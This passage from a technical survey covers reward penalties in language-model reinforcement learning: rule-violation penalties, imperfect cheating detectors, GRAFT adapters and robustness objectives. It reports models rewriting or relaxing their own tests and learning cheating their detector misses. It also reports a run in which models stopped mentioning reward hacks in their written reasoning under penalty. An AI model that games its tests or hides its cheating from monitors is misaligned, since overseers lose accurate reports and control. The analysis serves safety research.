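As an invented example, let the reference length be 100,000 tokens, with δ = 0.2, s = 1, γ = 2 and X = 0.3.

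| Attempt | Excess length | Deduction | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 110,000 tokens | 10% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Success, 140,000 tokens | 40% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Success, 160,000 tokens | 60% | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Success, 200,000 tokens | 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Success, 300,000 tokens | 200% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Failure, any length | – | 0 | 0.00 |

The cap keeps the reward for even the longest success well above that for a failure. If X were greater than 1, a quick failure could score higher than a slow success. Exempting failures from the penalty matters for a similar reason, since penalising long failures would let the policy raise its score on a hard prompt by giving up sooner.

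The effect on training depends on how the adjusted reward compares with the group's average. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts succeed and four of those are twice the reference length. Without the penalty, every success scores 0.25 above the average. With it, the shorter successes score 0.325 above the average and the long ones only 0.025 above. On an easier prompt, where 14 attempts succeed and two of them are that long, the long successes score 0.14 below the average, so training makes those correct solutions less likely. The developers want this if the shorter solutions are just as good, but the formula doesn't measure whether they are.

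A relative penalty also does not stop all attempts from growing longer together. If every successful attempt doubles in length, the reference length doubles too, and no attempt is penalised for the increase. The penalty discourages attempts that are long for their group, and it shortens attempts in general only to the extent that the policy still produces some short successes to learn from. Token counts and benchmark scores both rose during the *MiMo-V2.6* training run. The developers credit the penalty with better generalisation and slower growth in tokens, but they give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

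They do compare training with and without a different remedy, an AI grader that ranked the successful attempts at each coding task by quality so that training could shift credit towards the better ones. Without the grader, the number of steps and tokens grew quickly, more attempts ran into the length limit, and the success rate became hard to improve. With it, length grew slowly and the success rate was still rising at step 52. One of the grader's criteria was whether a solution made only the necessary changes. Some of the excess length may therefore have come from rewarding tidy and sprawling solutions equally. If so, a length penalty would leave that cause in place.

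### Penalising steps that break a rule

*RLVP* is about rules that an agent can break without failing its task. For example, an agent may be forbidden to phone customers outside business hours, but such a call may settle a billing dispute sooner, so a reward for settling disputes will encourage it.

*RLVP* is based on the observation that programs can detect bad steps far more easily than good ones. It is hard to judge whether an agent is getting closer to fixing a bug, but a short program can detect that the agent has just deleted a database or repeated a request that somebody refused a moment ago. *RLVP* runs a rule engine alongside the agent, which checks each action against the current state of the task before the action takes effect. An action that breaks a rule receives a penalty of λ, applied to its tokens. An action that fulfils an obligation, such as completing a required identity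 check, receives a credit of β.

Training treats the outcome reward and these step scores as two channels and normalises each within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, before adding them. The table shows why the order matters, using a simplified case in which each attempt has a single step score, breaking a rule subtracts 0.05 from that score, and the two channels have equal weight.

| Attempt | Outcome | Rule broken | Added, then normalised | Normalised, then added |
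|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | No | 1.05 | 2 |
| B | Success | Yes | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | Failure | No | −0.95 | 0 |
| D | Failure | Yes | −1.05 | −2 |

If the program adds the scores before normalising them, the outcome far outweighs the penalty, and training reinforces the rule-breaking success almost as strongly as the clean one. Normalising each score in a separate channel avoids this. In this simple case, dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the 0.05, so the penalty's strength depends on the weight given to each channel. Equal weights would be questionable here because they treat a clean failure and a rule-breaking success alike.

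The second channel also provides a learning signal when every attempt at a task fails. All the outcome rewards are then zero, so none differs from the average, but the attempts may still differ in how many rules they broke. This signal is useful early in training but risky, because the easiest way to break no rules is to do nothing. *RLVP* therefore keeps the outcome reward as the main incentive. It also starts training with a few scripted demonstrations of rule-abiding behaviour, and phases out the step scores once the agent reliably complies.

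On artificial system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on the outcome learned to do the work but broke rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, violations fell almost to zero and success rates stayed high for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The penalty without the credits and demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules.

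A more realistic test used TerminalBench, where the agent types commands into a real computer terminal. The model had 4 billion parameters. The figures are averages over five training runs, with the standard deviation after the ±.

| | Full method | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Task success | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

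Violations fell by 82% while the agent took three times as many productive actions, so inactivity does not explain the drop. The success rates are statistically indistinguishable, but both are too low to show much about how the penalty would affect the success of an agent that can do the tasks. With this much variation, a drop of a few percentage points would be undetectable. The artificial tasks provide better evidence of this effect because agents' success rates there were high enough to fall noticeably.

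*MiMo-V2.6* penalises a milder kind of bad step, such as calling a tool that does not exist or formatting the call wrongly. In a successful attempt, training does not reinforce the faulty tokens. In an unsuccessful one, it multiplies their negative weight by a factor κ. The method then rescales the other tokens so that the total positive and total negative weights stay the same. Without this correction, the extra negative weight can make the policy's output increasingly random. Suppose κ is 2 and a batch contains 1,000 tokens from below-average attempts, each with a weight of −0.5, and 100 of them are faulty. The faulty tokens go to −1, the others go to about −0.44, and the total remains −500.

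### What an imperfect detector rewards

A rule engine can check its own rules exactly, but nobody can list in advance every way to cheat by earning reward without doing the task. Developers therefore rely on detectors, such as keyword searches or other language models, which make mistakes. If a penalty depends on what the detector flags, a model can earn reward by evading detection.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, and a small calculation with invented numbers illustrates it. Honest work succeeds 60% of the time and earns 1 point when it does. Cheating always earns the point. One kind of cheating is easy to detect and another is hard. The detector also flags 2% of honest attempts by mistake, and each flag subtracts P points.

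| Strategy | Share flagged | Average reward, no penalty | P = 2 | P = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 2% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Easily detected cheating | 90% | 1.00 | −0.80 | −12.50 |
| Hard-to-detect cheating | 5% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Without a penalty, both kinds of cheating earn the policy the same reward. A penalty of 2 points eliminates the first kind and leaves the second as the best available strategy. The detector then flags almost no cheating, even though the second kind remains.

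A larger penalty can help, within limits. If honest work succeeds with probability h, and the detector flags a share d of the cheating and f of the honest work, honesty pays better when

P × (d − f) > 1 − h.

Here that requires a penalty above 0.4/0.03, or about 13.3 points. If the detector never flags the second kind of cheating, no penalty is large enough, and raising P only increases the punishment for honest attempts that the detector flags by mistake.

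The formula also shows that an imperfect detector can be good enough if it misses every kind of cheating equally often. If it misses 30% of each kind and P = 2, every kind averages 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 points, well below honest work. The harm comes from blind spots, which are kinds of cheating that the detector consistently misses and the policy can learn to prefer.

### Experiments with blind spots

Ward and colleagues built training tasks around such blind spots. In the largest task, a model with 8 billion parameters had to combine given numbers to reach a target value, then return both its solution and the program that tests it. The reward depended only on whether the solution passed that test. The model could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that accepts anything, or more subtly by relaxing the test's rules. The detector caught every case in which the model replaced the test,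 but none in which it relaxed the rules.

Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts, including 1.6% where it relaxed the rules. When trained with no penalty, it learned to replace the test on most attempts. When trained with a penalty on flagged attempts, it stopped replacing the test but relaxed the rules about 26% of the time. The detector missed this cheating, so a developer who relied on it alone would have concluded that the final policy was honest. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference, as the formula predicts when d is zero.

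A much smaller model showed the same pattern in six toy tasks. In one task, the model answered simple questions and earned a small bonus for inserting any of four filler words into answers about colour. The detector recognised three of the words, and a penalty taught the model to use the fourth consistently. Discarding flagged attempts without a penalty also left a high rate of undetectable cheating in the six tasks, because attempts that passed the filter still earned their full reward.

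These experiments show that penalties can replace detected cheating with undetected cheating, but not how often this happens. Ward and colleagues chose tasks and detectors where it would happen. Before the main training on the number puzzle, they also gave the model examples that made it try cheating more consistently, which matters because a policy cannot learn a kind of undetected cheating that it never tries.

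Other evidence is more favourable to penalties. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of remedies for reward hacking in coding tasks, found that penalising flagged attempts reduced reward hacking more than discarding them did, across detectors of different accuracy. With weaker detectors, however, penalties also reduced coding performance more than discarding did, as one would expect if false alarms caused honest attempts to be penalised. In some cases, the model learned to exploit flaws in a detector. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* goes beyond code, with tasks where a 4-billion-parameter model can earn reward by flattering the user in a medical chat, and notes that general understanding of how to use detectors in training is still limited.

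A falling detection rate is hard to interpret because cheating may have shifted to forms that the detector misses. *MiMo-V2.6* sets the reward to zero when its grader confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, and confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. That low rate could mean that the policy rarely cheated or that it cheated in ways the grader could not confirm. Before training, the developers had a separate agent search the training environments for exploits, closed the ones it found, and repeated the process until it found no more. This is more reassuring than the low rate, because closing an exploit also removes the incentive to conceal its use.

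### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Models often mention in it that they are about to take a shortcut. This makes the reasoning very useful for detecting cheating, but developers may also be tempted to penalise what the model writes there.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% over the course of training.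 Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 by the end. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 and roughly 80 of the later 126. The number it left unmentioned therefore roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. So the 61% fall in terminology was mostly a change in vocabulary, and anyone who tracked only the terms would have thought the penalty was working very well.

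In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, although the comparison involves only two runs. Google cites this as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

A penalty applied only to a model's final output may still change its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on toy tasks, tested such a penalty. When the penalty discouraged the model from admitting in its answer that it had cheated in a certain way, the admission disappeared from the reasoning as well. The same network writes both, so behaviour learned in one can carry over to the other. Google's comparison run did not show this effect. The results may differ because the research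 note penalised mentioning something, which is close to training the model to stay silent about it. Neither result settles what happens in a large training run where the penalty targets the cheating itself.

### Learning to cheat in parameters that can be deleted

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), a way to use a detector without rewarding the policy for evading it. GRAFT does not change the reward. The policy may learn to cheat during training, but the method tries to confine that learning to a part of the network that the developers then delete. GRAFT builds on gradient routing, a technique from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), who used masks to control which parameters each piece of training data can change.

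GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two equally sized sets of new neurons to every layer. One set, the retain adapter, is meant to hold the skills the developers want, and the other, the forget adapter, is meant to hold the cheating. Both are switched on while the policy attempts its tasks. After each batch, the detector's verdict on each attempt determines which adapter learns from it.

| Attempt | Update to retain adapter | Update to forget adapter |
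|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Normal | Normal |
| Flagged as cheating | None | Doubled |
| Separate practice task, with the forget adapter switched off | Normal | None |

Flagged attempts update only one adapter, so doubling that update keeps the policy learning detected cheating about as fast as undetected cheating. At the normal rate, the policy would learn detected cheating about half as fast, and the detector would act as a weak penalty with the same bad incentive.

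GRAFT also leaves flagged attempts out of the average it uses as a baseline. Suppose a group of eight contains four flagged attempts and one honest success that each earned 1 point, and three honest failures that earned 0. With the flagged attempts included, the average is 0.625, so the honest success is 0.375 above it and each failure is 0.625 below. These differences sum to −1.5 across the four honest attempts, and the retain adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. Without the flagged attempts, the average is 0.25, so the success is 0.75 above it, each failure is 0.25 below, and the differences sum to zero.

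Only the practice tasks train the model without its forget adapter, which is how the developers will eventually use it. For the number puzzle, Ward and colleagues used ordinary programming problems where cheating was impossible.

### How well it works

On the number puzzle, the policy replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it cheated on 1.6% of attempts, below the 4.7% before training. In a version where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When the researchers let both adapters learn from everything and then deleted one, the policy still cheated on about 22% of attempts, so most of the effect comes from directing the updates.

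Undetected cheating updates both adapters, so it needs a separate explanation. It hardly arose on the number puzzle, because the policy was already earning full reward by replacing the test and had little to gain from another trick. This does not explain the results on some of the toy tasks, where the policy kept producing undetected cheating throughout training and deleting the forget adapter still removed most of it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter learns something general about cheating and so already makes undetected cheating likely, which leaves less for the retain adapter to learn. They describe their evidence as limited.

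The researchers also gave the trained models programming problems that allowed cheating. The models could write the expected answers directly into their solutions, which had not been possible in the number puzzle. The table shows how often they did this and the average share of hidden tests that their solutions passed.

| Training | Answers written in | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 28.7% |
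| No remedy | 31.2% | 19.5% |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | 28.8% | 25.5% |
| GRAFT, both adapters active | 30.8% | 27.2% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 7.6% | 31.3% |
| Practice tasks only | 7.2% | 46.4% |

The penalty eliminated the form of cheating it targeted but barely reduced this new form. The comparison makes GRAFT look somewhat better than it should, because its practice tasks were programming problems of a similar type, and the model trained only on such problems did best. The drop from 30.8% to 7.6% is more informative, since both figures come from the same trained model.

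A last experiment used a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained only on honest recordings cheated on about 30% and one that used the two adapters without directing the updates cheated on about 80%. Without those instructions, nearly all the models cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run. The labels were a random sample of the cheating, so the experiment did not test a detector that consistently misses some kinds of cheating.

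### Where GRAFT falls short

Because GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged, it cannot help a policy that has stopped trying to do the task. In a harder version of one toy task, the model could not easily tell which prompts allowed cheating, so it tried to cheat on all of them and never produced an honest attempt for training to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it removed the incentive for the kind of cheating that was detected.

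Deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful skills, because honest attempts update both adapters. GRAFT often ended with lower performance on the intended task than a penalty did. The practice tasks limit this loss. Without them, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six toy tasks and below the starting model's in another, though leaving them out made no significant difference on the number puzzle. Ward and colleagues found suitable practice tasks difficult to design for the toy experiments, and in all six they used the original task with a penalty on flagged attempts. This puts the detector back into the reward for a small part of training.

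Inoculation prompting, a simpler method, adds an instruction to the prompt during training and removes it afterwards. It needs no detector during training, and it matched GRAFT on both honesty and performance when only half of the number puzzles allowed cheating.

The detectors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple programs whose blind spots the researchers had designed. Developers are more likely to use language models as detectors, and a language model's mistakes are harder to characterise. Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several detectors could use some to set penalties and others to direct updates. Judging by the formula for P, the detectors best suited to setting penalties are those that catch every known kind of cheating far more often than they flag honest work.

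## Over-optimisation of particular scenarios and robustness across them

Penalties on cheating address faulty rewards, but training can favour some scenarios even when every reward is correct. Training maximises the average reward across scenarios, and the easiest way to raise that average is often to specialise in some of them.

### Why an average favours specialisation

Suppose a policy divides one unit of effort between two scenarios. A unit of effort yields 10 points in scenario A and 2 in scenario B. If x is the share of effort devoted to A, the rewards are 10x and 2(1 − x), and their sum is 2 + 8x. The sum is highest at x = 1, where the policy gets 10 points in A and none in B.

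Now suppose training adds up log(1 + reward) instead. The total is log(1 + 10x) + log(3 − 2x), which is highest where

10/(1 + 10x) = 2/(3 − 2x).

This gives x = 0.7, so A earns 7 and B earns 0.6. The logarithm is concave, so each further point of reward adds less than the one before. The first points in B are therefore worth more than the last points in A.

A variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance between scenarios from the mean reward. In this example, the best share of effort is x = 1/6 + 1/(18λ), up to a maximum of 1. A worst-group objective maximises the lower of the two rewards, which makes them equal.

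| Objective | Effort on A | Reward in A | Reward in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Sum of log(1 + reward) | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.1 | 0.72 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 1 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Worst scenario | 0.17 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Each method has a weakness. If B yielded only 0.1 per unit of effort, maximising the worst-group objective would put 99% of the effort into B and give a reward of about 0.1 in each scenario, while maximising the logarithm would put no effort into B. A variance penalty can also lower the reward in the better scenario without raising it in the worse one. If the reward in B were always 1 and the reward in A could reach 5 without affecting B, the penalty with λ = 1 would keep the reward in A at 2.

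### Concave rewards and hard questions

When answers are either right or wrong, the average reward on a question is the policy's probability p of solving it. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that common algorithms maximise different functions of p. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, maximises the average of p. Training only on correct samples approximately maximises the average of log p, and GRPO approximately maximises the average of arcsin(√p).

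Decugis and colleagues showed that, under the plain average, a question contributes to the update in proportion to p(1 − p). For each of the other two objectives, the weight is p(1 − p) multiplied by the slope of its function.

| Success rate p | Average of p | arcsin(√p) | log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

If training maximises the average of log p, where p is the policy's success rate on a question, a question that the policy solves 2% of the time gets about twice the weight of one it solves half the time. If training maximises the plain average of p, it gets only about a twelfth of the weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes log p for this reason. Its method estimates the objective from a limited number of attempts, and the estimate becomes exact only as that number approaches infinity.

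*SERA* (2026) calculates that, with N attempts at a question the policy solves with probability p, the expected update is only 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1) times the intended one. For N = 16, this factor is nearly 1 when p is 50% but only 0.26 when p is 2%, so the hardest questions lose most of their extra weight. *SERA* therefore gives low-success questions more attempts while keeping the total number the same. This does not help with questions the policy never solves.

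The same argument applies when a single answer receives several rewards. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that, in a weighted sum, several slightly positive scores can offset one dangerously low score. It also points out that a weighted sum keeps rewarding improvements in qualities that are already more than good enough. The paper therefore transforms each reward before adding it to the sum.

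### A variance penalty between groups

In an early experiment with language models, *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used a variance penalty. The researchers added a classifier to PPO's critic and trained it to sort the policy's attempts into two groups that differed as much as possible in performance, rather than labelling the groups in advance. At the same time, they trained the policy to reduce that difference. They also weakened the KL penalty for attempts that the classifier placed in the worse group, which gave the policy more freedom on hard prompts.

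The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a model trained by PPO with an ordinary KL penalty. Some of the comparisons were ties.

| Prompts | Wins | Losses | Wins without variance penalty | Losses without variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40.4% | 25.9% | 31.1% | 30.1% |
| Requests for help | 29.5% | 6.7% | 23.4% | 19.5% |
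| Summaries | 34.1% | 17.7% | 29.3% | 24.4% |

Human judges gave similar verdicts on the full method. The variance penalty produced most of the gain, since the adaptive KL penalty alone barely beat the baseline on harmful requests. PPO without the method produced some very high rewards on the training data but a lower average, which is consistent with over-optimising a few kinds of prompt.

The penalty applied to a quantity used in the policy update, the log-probability of each action multiplied by the reward that followed, rather than directly to the groups' rewards. Two groups can match on this quantity even if the policy works better for one than the other.

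### Giving more weight to the worst tasks

*Multi-Task GRPO* starts from a worst-group objective and shows why the strict version works badly. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), logic puzzles (Zebra) and puzzles about inferring a rule from examples (ARC). The strict objective put nearly all the weight on whichever task was currently worst and gave Countdown almost none after the early steps. Taking recent improvement into account as well as reward prevented this collapse.

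Weights alone were not enough, because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if every attempt earns the same reward. Such prompts were much more common in ARC than in Zebra. If 80% of ARC prompts and 20% of Zebra prompts were uninformative, sampling the two equally would give Zebra four times as many useful prompts. The method therefore keeps sampling until each task's share of useful prompts matches its weight. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* also reports that tasks with large updates force developers to lower the learning rate for all tasks, so tasks with small updates learn too slowly.

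In a test with easy, medium and hard versions of all three puzzles, the setting that put the most weight on low rewards gave accuracy on the worst task 16 percentage points higher than GRPO and 6 points higher than DAPO, but it reduced average accuracy. With less weight on low rewards, accuracy was higher than DAPO's on the hard tasks and lower on the easy ones.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, instead group prompts by how often the policy currently solves them. If L_b is the average loss in group b, their method approximately minimises

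(1/η) log Σ exp(ηL_b),

which exceeds the worst group's loss by at most (log B)/η for B groups. This is a softened worst-group objective, because it weights each group in proportion to exp(ηL_b). With losses of 1 and 2, the worse group gets 73% of the weight at η = 1 and over 99% at η = 5.

In a small study on mathematics problems, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. However, the study set its weights using losses from GRPO's own training objective. *Multi-Task GRPO* warns against using these losses to set weights, because the objective can be zero both when every answer is right and when every answer is wrong.

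### Protection against errors in the reward

A policy that performs evenly across its training scenarios can still fail if the reward was wrong, if something disturbs its sensors or motors, or if it meets a new kind of scenario. Researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to any of these, but a method that protects against one may not protect against the others.

For reward errors, *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* proves that training with a convex penalty on the policy is equivalent to training against an imaginary adversary who alters the reward. Let Δ(a) be the amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward for action a, with a negative Δ(a) meaning an increase. For a KL penalty with coefficient β, the adversary may choose any alteration that satisfies

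Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1.

For every such alteration, the policy's average altered reward is at least its penalised score:

E_π[r − Δ] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀).

The proof for a single decision is short. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

E_π[Δ] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β E_π[log(π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/β)/π(a))] ≤ β log Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/β).

The right-hand side is at most zero for every permitted alteration, so the guarantee holds. The worst permitted alteration is Δ(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which lowers the reward most for the actions whose probability increased by the largest factor during training.

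In the earlier example of the machine with three effort levels, the KL-penalised policy with β = 0.25 had a penalised score of 0.385. The worst alteration changes the rewards from 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0.385 each, so the policy gains nothing by favouring any action. The policy's true reward was 0.19, well below this supposed minimum, because the wear that the proxy left out was not a permitted alteration. The condition requires the adversary to raise some rewards in order to lower others, but wear only lowers rewards.

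The last line of the proof still gives a weaker guarantee. For the wear in this example, the sum in the condition is 2.38 instead of 1, which lowers the guaranteed minimum by 0.25 × log 2.38, or about 0.22, to 0.17. If the proxy's overestimates are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the sum is infinite and there is no guarantee, which is the problem Kwa and colleagues identified.

A plain action cost gives no comparable protection. Because λΣπ(a)c(a) is linear in the probabilities, by the same argument the adversary can subtract at most λc(a) from each action's reward. The penalty therefore protects the policy only against the cost that the designers already specified. The policy also tends to choose a single action, so any other error in that action's reward affects it fully. If effort 0.5 had a further hidden cost of 1, the machine with the action penalty would lose the full 1 point,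 while the KL-penalised machine would lose 0.78.

### Alterations that do not affect behaviour

Some changes to a reward do not affect which policy is best. Potential-based shaping, for example, assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount on average, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

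Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, remove these redundant changes from the adversary's options by keeping one representative reward from each family of equivalent rewards. Suppose two actions lead to the same next state and each earns between 0 and 1. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 rank policies in the same way as rewards of 0.4 and 0.1, because only the difference matters. Liu and colleagues prove that keeping only the representatives leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, once Φ is set to zero at the start. For KL penalties, the worst-case return equals the return under the representative reward, minus the penalty and a constant. A matching result holds for entropy bonuses.

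Since the worst-case return is the same, any benefit must come from easier training. In a small grid world, Liu and colleagues trained a policy against an explicit adversary and found that much of the adversary's updates went into changes that could not affect the ranking. Removing those changes raised the worst-case return. For larger tasks, they trained a network to estimate Φ, subtracted the shaping term and used PPO. With a KL penalty, return under the original reward rose from 1,583 to 3,288 on HalfCheetah and by 12% to 37% on seven other tasks.

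The evidence on reward errors is weaker. Liu and colleagues altered the rewards during training so that walking backwards could also be rewarded, then measured performance with the original reward. On Walker2d, with an entropy bonus and a shift of 3, their method scored −188 and the standard one −260. Both had scored around 3,000 without the alteration, so neither was robust to an error of this size. In a follow-up test, the score fell steadily as they added the removed shaping term back, which supports their explanation.

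### Disturbed observations

A robot can have a correct reward and still fail because its sensor readings are slightly wrong. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who may change each reading by up to a set amount. Let J(π) be the policy's normal return and J(π_wc) its return under the best possible attack. They prove that

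J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ (2R_max/(1 − γ)²) × E[D(π, π_wc)],

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. D, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. The result corrects the constant in an earlier bound.

The bound is too loose to certify a policy. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 20,000, although the two returns cannot differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if D averages less than 0.01. It is more useful as a guide for training, which should penalise any change in the policy's actions when its readings change slightly.

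In practice, Andam and colleagues penalise a KL divergence that limits D. This penalty compares the policy's actions on a correct reading with its actions on a disturbed one, so it has no reference policy. It resembles the spatial term in CAPS but uses the worst disturbance in a range instead of random noise.

The researchers also derive bounds for two existing methods. Radial trains the policy on its PPO loss under the worst disturbance, and WocaR-RL favours actions whose value stays high under attack. Both bounds contain the same divergence term, which suggests adding the KL penalty should help both methods. The table gives the normal return followed by the lowest average return under three families of attack.

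| Task | WocaR-RL | WocaR-RL with KL penalty | Radial | Radial with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,666 / −89 | 4,786 / 4,397 | 4,054 / 4,028 | 5,272 / 4,614 |
| Hopper | 3,317 / 596 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 3,487 / 859 | 2,877 / 1,054 |
| Walker2d | 6,403 / 185 | 4,800 / 4,444 | 3,114 / 543 | 4,588 / 3,977 |

The penalty improved the worst return in all six comparisons and reduced the normal return in four. On Walker2d, however, a policy trained with the penalty alone had a worst return of only 401, so the penalty does not reliably protect a policy by itself. Versions that adjusted the penalty's weight during training had the highest worst return on each task. The tests were demanding, with 2,328 trained attackers per method and task. The researchers reported only the most robust policy from each set of training runs, so a typical run may be less robust.

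### Disturbed actions

Disturbances can also affect what a robot does after its policy has chosen an action. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that an entropy bonus combined with a penalty for failure made policies more robust to such noise. Their policies maximise

(expected return) + α(expected entropy) − p(expected failures),

with all three totals discounted over time. The temperature α sets the value of randomness, and p is the failure penalty.

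Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions. In open space it can choose among all four at random, for an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. Next to a cliff only three moves are safe, so a policy that avoids falling can have an entropy of at most log 3, or 1.10. The entropy bonus therefore makes squares near the cliff less attractive, and the robot keeps its distance. If noise then pushes it one square off course, it is less likely to fall.

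The failure penalty p has to grow with the temperature α. In a simplified case with four moves that are equal except that one causes a failure, the policy chooses the bad move with probability e^(−p/α)/(3 + e^(−p/α)). With p = 10, this is about 0.0015% at α = 1, but 11% at α = 10. No finite penalty makes this probability zero, but Massiani and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, the most likely action in each state is safe if a safe one exists. They therefore tested policies that always take the most likely action.

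Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot without noise, then added random errors to the actions. Policies trained at higher temperatures avoided failure at higher noise levels. The pendulum earned more reward for leaning towards 40 degrees, but at high temperatures it stayed closer to upright. The hopping robot moved more slowly at high temperatures, and sometimes learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying healthy. They call this arguably the most robust behaviour, though it does not accomplish the task.

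### Tests in new scenarios

Most of this work did not test performance on unfamiliar tasks, and robustness to noise on a familiar task is weak evidence of it.

| Work | What was new at test time |
|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Different sources of harmful requests and of texts to summarise |
| Panaganti and colleagues | Other mathematics tests and a set of science questions |
| *Multi-Task GRPO* | New problems of the kinds used in training |
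| *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* | Only the reward, in theory and small examples |
| Liu and colleagues | A moved target on one task |
| Andam and colleagues | Attacks on the training tasks |
| Massiani and colleagues | Action noise on the training tasks |

Zheng and colleagues trained their summariser on Reddit posts and also tested it on news articles. It lost to PPO without a KL penalty in 32.2% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 12.8% on news. This shows that it held up better than PPO on unfamiliar text, but the comparison is relative, so PPO's own decline could account for much of the change.

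Panaganti and colleagues trained on mathematics alone. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.5% on the science questions in GPQA when trained with GRPO, and 40.9% when they reweighted the difficulty groups. On the AIME mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 11.3% to 12.9%. A separate method, which kept the prompts' weights equal but gave some groups more attempts within the same total, reached 38.5% on GPQA and 14.0% on AIME. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they do not show whether the gains would last with longer training. ARMOR's gains on mathematics, by contrast, came with slightly lower scores on general knowledge and science.

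Liu and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach a target, then tested it with the target moved. Their method earned a higher return than the standard one at every distance tested, but it already had a higher return with the original target. The robots that moved from simulation to real hardware faced a larger change.

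## Setting the strength of a penalty

Most of the methods described so far depend on choosing the penalty coefficient λ well. If λ is too small, the policy still gains more reward from extreme behaviour than it loses to the penalty. If λ is too large, the policy may learn to do nothing.

### How a penalty teaches inaction

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses λ points each time it breaks a rule. Careful work succeeds 60% of the time and breaks no rules, while a shortcut succeeds 80% of the time and breaks one. Careful work earns 0.6 on average and the shortcut earns 0.8 − λ, so the shortcut is better when λ is below 0.2 and careful work is better for any λ above that.

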